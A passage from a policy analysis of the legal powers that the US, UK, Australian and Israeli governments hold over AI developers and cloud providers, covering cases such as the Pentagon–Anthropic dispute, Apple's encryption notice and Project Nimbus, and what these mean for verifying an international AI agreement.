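The American government's main power to take over industrial capacity comes from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department adviser on national security law, distinguishes two powers in the Act's first title in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

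Under the priorities power, the president can put a defense order ahead of a company's other orders. The government does this routinely, including for software and IT services. Under the other, much broader power, the president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government has barely used allocation since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as aluminum and copper. The Trump and Biden administrations did use these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

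Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Rozenshtein thinks courts would be skeptical if the government used the act to demand a new product, such as an AI model retrained without its safety limits. He considers it unresolved whether an existing model would count as new if its contractual restrictions were removed.

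A cloud provider would have much more trouble making this argument. It already rents AI chips by the hour, so an order for 60,000 of them for 90 days would be for its ordinary product in an unusual quantity. The act therefore fits computing capacity better than AI models, and it gives Washington a clearer claim on a private cluster than the requisition clause in China's Intelligence Law gives Beijing. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order risks up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The act also protects a company from damages if complying forces it to break contracts with other customers.

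The Defense Production Act does not itself require a company to keep an order secret, so secrecy would again depend on classification. Customers who lost their chips would notice, though they might not learn why. The act's main powers also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the latest extension ran through September.

The act can also yield information. Its seventh title was the legal basis for President Biden's 2023 requirement that developers report large training runs.

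### Yahoo in the surveillance court

Yahoo is the best-documented case of a large American company fighting a secret national security order. In 2007, the government used the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of section 702, to direct Yahoo to help with warrantless surveillance of some of its customers. Yahoo refused and challenged the directives before the surveillance court.

The hearing was lopsided because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, according to its opinion, let the government file a classified appendix that only the judge could see, although Yahoo's lawyers held security clearances and had asked for a redacted copy. On April 25, 2008, the court found the directives lawful and ordered Yahoo to comply. It ruled that they remained binding even though most of the Protect America Act had expired. That precedent helps the government now that section 702 has also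 lapsed.

Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* reports that the court refused and that Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt. The Intercept (2014) quotes Yahoo's general counsel as saying that the government had threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. The government wanted the fine to double every week, so the fines would have totaled about $7.2 billion after twelve weeks, which the NZ Herald gives as Yahoo's total revenue for 2008. The appeal took longer than that. The Justice Department later said that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court and still did not comply. That is a fair point about procedure, but no company could have paid such a fine for long.

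Yahoo lost the appeal on August 22, 2008. The court published a redacted opinion the following January that hid the company's name. The government did not let Yahoo identify itself until June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked details of the agency's programs. Yahoo released about 1,500 pages of the file in 2014 and more in 2016. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Intercept, officials had meanwhile used the ruling to press other companies to comply.

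A foreign verifier watching in 2009 would have learned that a provider had gone to court and lost, but not which one. Yahoo did everything within the law that could be expected of a principled gatekeeper, yet for almost five years it could not tell anyone outside. Congress has since let outside lawyers argue against the government in some of these cases, which Yahoo welcomed, but those lawyers also work in secret.

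### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail the largely public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

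On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's business partners. He might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that is too dangerous to use is unlikely to also be essential.

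Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, though Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Read literally, the announcement covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also supply computing power to Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March. There is no public sign that the administration ever issued a Defense Production Act order against the company.

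The threat may have been useful anyway. Rozenshtein argued at the time that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Anthropic did not change its behavior, but other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The rulings conflict:

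- On August 27, the federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the procurement law it relied on, which gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from all dealings with a supplier. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.
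- On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The difference in statutes partly explains the result. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the government's argument that the designations were "distinct agency actions". But the judges also disagreed about how much to trust the Pentagon. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with a model it had already delivered. At the appeal hearing, Katsas was more concerned with the model the Pentagon would need three months later. At the same hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called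 the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, so the Washington designation stood.

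Anthropic's case could either encourage or discourage a cloud provider that is deciding whether to refuse a sensitive request. Anthropic refused publicly, no one went to prison, and one court ruled in its favor. But it told the appeals court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and companies like Amazon and Microsoft have far more federal business to lose. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict.

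### The June export controls

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department sent a letter barring the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company decided it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and did so the same evening.

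Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company they were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which block the underlying model's hacking abilities. Within hours, Anthropic publicly disputed that this justified a recall. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, after the company had added safeguards. Access returned the next day.

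Export controls stop a company from supplying something but do not let the government use it, so they would not help Washington carry out a secret training run. They would still be a powerful way to punish a provider that refused to help. An official can impose them by letter in an afternoon, and the company starts losing revenue immediately, even if a court later overturns them.

Export controls could also obstruct inspections. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June controls, he specifically included deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. While the controls applied, a foreign inspector would have needed a US license to examine either model at Anthropic's offices. A government violating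 an AI agreement could use the same rule to keep inspectors away from a model and cite ordinary national security reasons. The agreement would therefore need to exempt inspectors from export controls in advance.

### How far companies restrain the state

Rozenshtein had a more hopeful theory of all this in 2018. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), he argued that scholars had overlooked an important check on government surveillance, namely the companies whose cooperation it depends on. Firms like Apple, Google and Facebook have financial and ideological reasons to resist requests for their users' data. He described how they do it:

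- They insist on correct procedure, give the minimum the law requires and go to court often.
- They design products, such as encrypted phones, that make surveillance harder.
- They campaign to turn legislators and the public against surveillance.

This resistance also draws in other institutions. A company that sues forces a judge to examine what an agency is doing, and one that complains in public may get the attention of Congress or officials who worry about trade. Rozenshtein did not think such resistance was always good, because companies that redesign their products can also defeat lawful surveillance that voters support.

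His leading example was Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple fought the order openly, and in a similar case in New York a magistrate judge rejected the government's demand. But the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the San Bernardino phone and dropped the case before an appeal could settle the law.

Figures on routine requests suggest that companies mostly comply. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, reports that in one six-month period Google received 16,823 government requests and Twitter 2,111, and that each gave at least some information in about 80% of cases. These figures are compatible with Rozenshtein's argument, since a company can narrow a request before it complies, and most requests probably concerned ordinary crimes. But they suggest that resistance more often limits how much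 information the government gets than prevents it from getting any.

The Anthropic dispute supports his theory better. The company negotiated over contract language for months, went to court and argued its case publicly. It received supporting briefs from retired military officers, former judges, industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Nothing comparable has happened in China, where the nearest documented case is Alibaba's and Tencent's resistance to sharing loan data with a credit-scoring company. This difference matters to a verifier because an American company that receives an unclassified order to supply compute for a forbidden project can challenge it in open court, where the verifier can read the filings.

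The theory is weaker for computing power than for user data. A company that hands over its customers' emails may lose their trust, so it has a commercial reason to resist. When the government wants to rent chips, it is the customer, so the company has a commercial reason to agree. If one provider objects, another can take the contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. Kraakman's third condition for gatekeepers concerns this problem of wrongdoers being able to take their business elsewhere.

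### Classified contracts and government computers

AI suppliers see very little of classified work, and a company can't resist a use it doesn't know about. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were "purely contractual". The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. It also could not read the prompts or directly see what the Pentagon did with its models. A monitoring tool in the government version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them. Anthropic therefore could not have told a verifier whether the Pentagon was using Claude for forbidden work.

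Contracts are also becoming a weaker restraint. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". A use forbidden by an international agreement could still be lawful under that clause, because US courts do not enforce every treaty as domestic law. Unless Congress passed a law to carry out the agreement, the Pentagon could argue that its contractors had no grounds to object.

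A cloud provider knows more than a model developer because it runs the machines, but much of its government business takes place in separate facilities where only cleared staff work. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, covering every level of classification. An executive without clearance who signed a report to a verifier might not know about a classified training run, and one with clearance would commit a crime by including it.

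No American statute clearly allows the government to order a company to lie to a foreign inspector, and such an order would raise serious First Amendment problems. But the Securities Exchange Act excuses public companies from their duty to keep accurate books when they act on a written national security directive from an agency head with presidential authority. The agency must keep a file of these directives and send a yearly summary to the congressional intelligence committees, but investors don't see them. A verifier who checked a provider's reports against its accounts could therefore find that they matched even though both were wrong.

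The government can also bypass providers and use its own machines. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs classified simulations for the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each with a nominal peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it reached 34% of that peak, the share that Heim and colleagues assumed for a commercial cluster, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days. Its designers built it for physics, so training might well take longer.

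## Foreign providers under a host state's orders: Apple in Britain, Google and Amazon in Israel

China and the United States can give orders to cloud providers whose headquarters and data centers are both inside their borders. Many other governments host data centers that belong to foreign companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, run large sites in Britain, Australia and Israel. If one of those governments wanted to do forbidden AI work on the companies' machines, it would have to deal with a provider that also answers to the US government. A verifier might hope that the provider would refuse or report the work.

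No public case involves a foreign provider and a forbidden training run, so the best evidence comes from disputes over data. Britain ordered Apple to keep access to its users' files, and Israel signed a contract that reportedly limits what Google and Amazon can refuse.

### Britain's secret notices

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a communications company a "technical capability notice". Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice obliges the company to build and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorize surveillance. That help can include removing encryption that the company applied. The act's definitions are broad enough to cover companies that store messages and files online, and a notice can bind a company based abroad.

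A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve each notice before the Home Secretary gives it. The company can then ask for a review, in which a Technical Advisory Board considers feasibility and cost and a Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. The company's last resort is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

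Section 255(8) forbids the company from revealing a notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) notes that the ban covers even disclosures to legislatures such as the US Congress. A company in Britain has more ways to object than one in China, but under the act it must use them in secret.

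A technical capability notice would not help the government much if it wanted to use a provider's chips. A "national security notice", under section 252 of the same act, looks more useful. It can require an operator in Britain to supply "services or facilities" that help an intelligence agency do its work more effectively, and the same ban on disclosure applies. An agency that wanted to train a forbidden model on a foreign company's cluster could argue that computing time is such a service. A Judicial Commissioner might reject the argument, but the public would probably not hear about that either.

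### Apple's encrypted backups

Apple normally holds the keys to the data that customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, so it can decrypt most of the data when it receives a warrant. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most of that data on the customer's devices. Apple then cannot decrypt that data for itself or for anyone who serves it with a warrant.

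The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly. A later court filing described it as covering iCloud users worldwide. The filing used "assumed facts", which the tribunal accepts without deciding whether they are true, so the notice's exact scope remains uncertain.

The public learned about the notice from a leak, which the Washington Post reported on February 7, 2025. Later that month, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, and in March it challenged the Home Office in the tribunal. The Home Secretary wanted to keep the existence of the case secret and leave the hearing off the daily court list. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused in April and allowed the public to know who was suing whom and over which power. Computer Weekly reported that members of the US Congress had also asked the tribunal to let Apple discuss the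 notice with them, but the judges replied that they had no power to allow it.

The White House had more success. President Trump said the British demand was like something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July, a British official told the Financial Times that the US vice president was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office would have to back down. On August 19, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data.

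The Home Office issued a new order a few weeks later. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it covered only users in Britain. The Financial Times quoted two senior British government figures as saying that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order. That October, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

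The sequence suggests that foreign ownership restrained Britain only while the order affected Americans. A provider's home government might fight harder against a forbidden training run, since a dangerous model could threaten its own people wherever the developer trained it. But it might overlook the run if the host was a close ally, or stay silent in exchange for something else.

In a letter to the tribunal in September 2026, two US legislators wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staffs about the dispute but had forbidden it to brief Congress. The judgment in the second case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) quotes the letter. If the letter is accurate, Britain used its gag to choose which officials in Apple's home country would hear the details. A government hiding forbidden AI work could similarly let a provider talk only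 to officials who were likely to stay quiet.

The judgment, published on November 19, 2026, confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Until then, the government had insisted that it could "neither confirm nor deny" this, and in February the information regulator had let the Home Office give that answer to a freedom-of-information request. Keenan and Basri write that no British court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes before.

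The judges' reasoning makes the ruling less encouraging for a verifier. A Home Office witness had said that ministers and officials consistently refused to confirm or deny the notice, and that an investigation had found no government source behind the press reports. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorized briefings to journalists, and concluded that official confirmation would tell hostile actors little they did not already know. That argument works only for a secret that has already leaked, so the judges would have had much less reason to confirm anything if nobody had talked to the press.

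The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027, partly behind closed doors. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that the tribunal has so far held open sessions that anyone can attend, private sessions that exclude the campaign groups that are also suing, and closed sessions that exclude even Apple.

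Accounts differ on whether Apple obeyed. FIPR, a British research group on information policy, describes Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection as a refusal of the Home Office's request. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it. Both descriptions are partly right. Apple apparently did not give Britain a way to read encrypted backups worldwide, but it can now decrypt new British customers' backups. Existing British users still had Advanced Data Protection in late November, although Apple had told them they would eventually have to turn it off.

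Apple could signal that something was wrong without mentioning the notice, because millions of people could see that a feature had disappeared. A cloud provider that supplies a government with a cluster has no public feature to withdraw. Its nearest equivalent would be to stop filing its regular report to the verifier, which would work only if the host state could not force it to file a false one.

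### Australia's assistance law

Australia addressed that last problem more directly than Britain did. Its Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018, gives police and intelligence agencies several ways to get help from technology companies, including foreign ones that serve Australians:

- A technical assistance request is voluntary. A company that agrees gets protection from civil lawsuits over the help it gives.
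- A technical assistance notice is compulsory, and covers help that the company is already able to give. The head of an agency can issue one.
- A technical capability notice is also compulsory, and can make a company build something new. The attorney-general issues it with the communications minister's approval.

When the law passed, a company that defied a compulsory notice faced a fine of up to about A$10 million. Anyone who reveals a request or notice without authority can go to prison for up to five years. In the law's first years, agencies relied almost entirely on voluntary requests. Companies may have helped willingly or because they expected a compulsory notice if they declined.

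The law's best-known limit is a ban on requiring any "systemic weakness", meaning a flaw that affects a whole class of technology. Agencies may still ask for a weakness that affects only a particular target's devices. The ban was a response to fears about encryption. It would not protect an AI agreement, because a company that lends the government 60,000 chips does not weaken anyone's security.

Companies may have to help conceal a covert operation, but a less famous clause of the act, which matters more here, excludes "making a false or misleading statement" and dishonest conduct from that duty. An Australian agency could therefore use the law to make a provider stay silent, but not to make it give a false report. The act also lets companies publish the total number of requests and notices they received over a period of at least six months.

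The act also lets a company defend itself against a fine by proving that obeying the order would have required it to break a foreign country's law in that country. This defense would help an American provider resist an Australian order about machines in Oregon, but not one about machines in Sydney.

### The Nimbus contract

A host state can also bind a foreign provider by contract. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion Israeli government contract to supply cloud and AI services for at least seven years. The users include ministries, security services and military units.

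In October 2025, a joint investigation by the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call revealed two unusual terms in Israel's contract with Google and Amazon. The reporting in *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret 'wink' to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) relied on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on people who knew about the negotiations.

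The first term forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products. According to the +972 account, which The Wire republished, this applies even if Israel breaks the companies' terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted this term because they feared that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might cause a provider to stop serving them.

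A Finance Ministry analysis concluded that Israel could use any service it liked as long as it did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The reference to Israeli law matters most for an AI agreement, because it lets the customer's own legislature decide what the provider must tolerate. The contract would allow AI work that the agreement forbids unless Israeli law also banned it. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause raises the same problem, but the Pentagon imposed it on American suppliers.

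The second term covers cases where another government demands Israel's data and forbids the provider to mention it. The contract reportedly requires Google and Amazon to tell Israel anyway, through a payment whose amount starts with the telephone code of the country that got the data, followed by zeros. The company would pay 1,000 shekels for the United States (code 1) and 3,900 for Italy (code 39). The payment is due within 24 hours of the data transfer. If a gag order prevents the company from even identifying the country this way, it pays 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

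Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that such payments could breach American secrecy orders, though other experts thought the scheme might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials apparently saw the risk, since the leaked documents state that the demands "might collide" with US law and leave the company to choose which obligation to violate.

Amazon, Google and Israel's Finance Ministry rejected the accusations. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to think it would evade its legal duties to the United States or any other country, and that its public description of the contract was still accurate. The ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law.

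These denials deal mainly with whether anyone broke the law. Neither company answered when the reporters asked if it had ever used the payment code, and Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The ministry attacked the article but confirmed that "stringent contractual obligations" protect Israel's vital interests. The terms therefore seem likely to be real. There is no public evidence that either company has ever sent a coded payment.

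If the code works as the documents describe, it undermines the main advantage of a foreign provider. Suppose US investigators suspected Israel of breaking an AI agreement and secretly obtained usage records from Amazon. Israel would learn of the disclosure within a day and could stop the work or move it before inspectors arrived.

A foreign provider may in any case know little about what its customers do. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv in early 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* adds that, according to the Guardian, the military told Amazon it planned to use the company's image-analysis service for facial recognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers,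 report claims* reports Amazon's reply that it has no "visibility" into the work customers run in its cloud. If both accounts are right, Amazon knew what the military said it would do but could not see whether it did it. Egan and Heim accepted the same weakness in their own scheme.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft, which had not signed the Nimbus contract, eventually cut off an Israeli military unit. In May 2025, after the Associated Press reported on its work for the Israeli military, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Fortune. On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025)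 announced a formal review led by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that the company's standard terms prohibit this type of use.

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to offer its customers. Capital Brief reported that Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

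The Jerusalem Post, which criticized the Guardian's reporting, explains why Microsoft could leave so easily. Microsoft could end its standard commercial contract with the unit on its own, whereas the Nimbus contract has an arbitration system and heavy sanctions for withdrawal. The data in dispute was also on a server outside Israel, while Nimbus data is mostly inside the country.

At Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands, Israel was a foreign customer with no power over the building or the people in it. Microsoft might have hesitated longer if the machines had been in Tel Aviv, even under the same contract. The episode shows that a provider may act against a state that is only its customer, but it is weaker evidence of how a provider would treat a state that hosts it.

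Microsoft also learned of the surveillance from journalists, after its own first inquiry had found nothing. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The cutoff came 50 days after the article, which is fast for a large company. But the storage system had been running since 2022, according to the Guardian, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations might need only 90 days.

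The unit could also turn to another provider. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon, whose contract would not let it object. One provider's refusal does little to stop the work if a competitor has agreed in advance never to refuse. An agreement that relied on providers to cut off forbidden work would have to override such clauses for every company in the country at once.

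### How much a second government helps

A foreign-owned provider has some people and records beyond the host state's reach. The US government can also put conditions on chips it licenses for data centers abroad.

The host state still controls the building and the local staff. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in the country, according to press reports at the time. The threat worked even though neither company's headquarters was in danger. A provider with a hundred engineers in a host country would have to consider the risk to them before it reported a secret training run there, even if its executives were free to speak.

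The provider's home government may not want to hear the report either. Washington objected to the British order when the order threatened Americans' data, but there is no public sign that it objected to the Nimbus terms or to the Israeli military's use of Azure. The pressure on Microsoft over Azure came from journalists and its own employees.

A verifier should therefore put more trust in a foreign provider if its home state is a rival of the host, because a rival has a strong reason to expose a violation. But rivals rarely let each other's companies run important data centers. In mainland China, a Chinese company operates Apple's iCloud service and stores the data inside the country, and Amazon and Microsoft also leave the operation of their Chinese cloud regions to local partners. Foreign-run data centers are common among friendly states, but there the provider's home government is more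 likely to ignore a violation.

Governments could make foreign providers more useful before anyone is under suspicion. Britain's gag allows disclosures that the Home Secretary permits, so when Britain joins an agreement, it could write into law a standing permission for reports to a verifier. Parties could also cancel contract terms that stop a provider from suspending forbidden work or require it to warn the customer about an investigation. Providers could have staff outside the host country prepare the reports from data that the machines send there automatically.

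A government that decided to cheat could still threaten employees or cut the data link. But if it had put the permission into a statute, it would have to repeal the statute in public or break its own law. A sudden loss of data from a large cluster would also give the verifier grounds to ask for an inspection.

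## The 2026 US chip rules that rely on customer screening

The US government has leverage over data centers abroad because American companies design most of the best AI chips. In 2026, the Commerce Department issued two export rules that use this leverage, and both depend on screening the people who use the chips remotely. The January 15 rule assigns the screening to the Chinese company that buys the chips, while the November 19 rule assigns it to data centers around the world that serve companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

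The November rule is much better suited to catching violations by the Chinese state, because a data center in Brazil, unlike a Chinese buyer, usually doesn't have to obey the Chinese government. The rule does little if the host government is helping to hide the work.

### The January rule on sales to China

Before 2026, US officials normally refused requests to export advanced AI chips to China, under a policy called "presumption of denial". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory.

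The rule defines that level partly by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing speed in US export rules. In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well over the TPP limit.

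Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay US orders or use up factory capacity that US buyers need. For each chip model, the total processing performance (TPP) sent to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.

The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in another country. A Chinese cloud provider could therefore find it easier to get H200s for Hangzhou than for Malaysia. The reason may be practical, since the chips have to pass through an American testing lab first. But a verifier would prefer the opposite, because in Malaysia a second government could at least inspect the building, while in Hangzhou the host state is also the provider's home state.

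### Who supplies the answers

The exporter, usually Nvidia or AMD, signs the license application. It cannot directly see what happens inside a Chinese data center, so it has to get most of the answers from the buyer.

| What the exporter must provide | Who has the information | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or certain weapons uses, and that no barred user will get remote access | The buyer | US officials, through intelligence or visits that China permits |
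| A description of the buyer's customer screening | The buyer | US officials can read the description, but only the buyer sees the screening |
| A list of intended cloud customers in or from China, Russia and six other places | The buyer | US officials can look up the names, but can't easily find missing ones |
| Assurance that trained models will not reach undisclosed or barred users | The buyer and its cloud customers | Almost nobody outside those companies |
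| A description of the site's physical security | The buyer | Anyone allowed to visit |
| Test results for a sample of each shipment | An independent US lab | US officials |
| Figures on sales and supply in the United States | The exporter | US officials |

The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It can easily do this for the last two rows of the table because the evidence is in the United States. The testing lab has to be American, can't have a financial stake in the deal, and picks the sample itself. But its tests only measure how fast a chip is, so they can't confirm who will use it.

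The end-use confirmation is much harder to check. American export officials cannot inspect a data center in China unannounced, because they need China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange the visit. A government hiding military work could delay the visit or remove the evidence first. Intelligence agencies might learn of the work some other way, but the certificate would not have helped them do so.

To meet the screening requirement, an exporter must describe the screening procedures but need not show that they work. A Chinese cloud provider could write an excellent manual for identifying military customers and then make an exception when the military asked. China's National Intelligence Law might also require the provider's staff to keep the exception secret. The exporter would have broken no rule, because the description it passed on matched the manual.

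A similar problem affects the list of remote users. The exporter submits the list with its license application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, although officials could set one as a condition of a particular license. A large cloud provider gains and loses customers every day, so even a complete and honest list would soon be out of date. A customer on the list could also be a front for someone else.

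The clause on model weights seems the least enforceable. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on other machines. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless the bureau approves. The buyer and its customers also may not give barred users remote access to what they trained. But weights can be copied without removing the original, and an exporter in California cannot detect the copying. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the clause would forbid them to publish any model trained on rented H200s, because publication would make the weights available to everyone, including the Chinese military.

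Physical security is easier to inspect, but the building's owner can still let a government team past the fences, guards and locked cages that stop thieves.

The rule bars military and intelligence users, companies on the Entity List, and work on missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An AI agreement would probably forbid some training runs no matter who carried them out. A Chinese civilian laboratory with Beijing's quiet support could answer every question honestly, keep every promise and qualify as a legitimate user of H200s, yet still violate the agreement by training an oversized general-purpose model. The published rule also doesn't limit how many chips one buyer may receive, and around 40,000 H200s would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

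### Critics, defenders and early results

In January 2026, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the new policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* similarly argues that the policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems, and that it will help Chinese developers build better frontier models by giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

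The bureau argued that the rule would preserve American leadership, citing the cap on exports, the protection of US supply and the "additional transparency" the bureau would get about what was being exported. Administration officials have also argued more generally that it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to buy from Huawei. The government also had a financial interest, since President Trump announced in December 2025 that it would take 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales.

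These defenses mostly concern competition with China and don't address the objection that the buyer is vouching for itself. But the point about transparency deserves more credit than the critics give it. A licensed sale, unlike smuggling, leaves a record of how many chips went to China, how fast they are and who first received them. A verifier could start an inventory from that record even if it ignored everything the buyer wrote about its customers.

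The rule did not immediately lead to large shipments. The bureau expected only about 100 more license applications a year. In late February 2026, six weeks after the rule took effect, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

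### Why renting abroad was legal

The January rule dealt with chips going to China, but Chinese companies were already renting American chips located in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access through the cloud the "path of least resistance" around limits on physical exports.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014.

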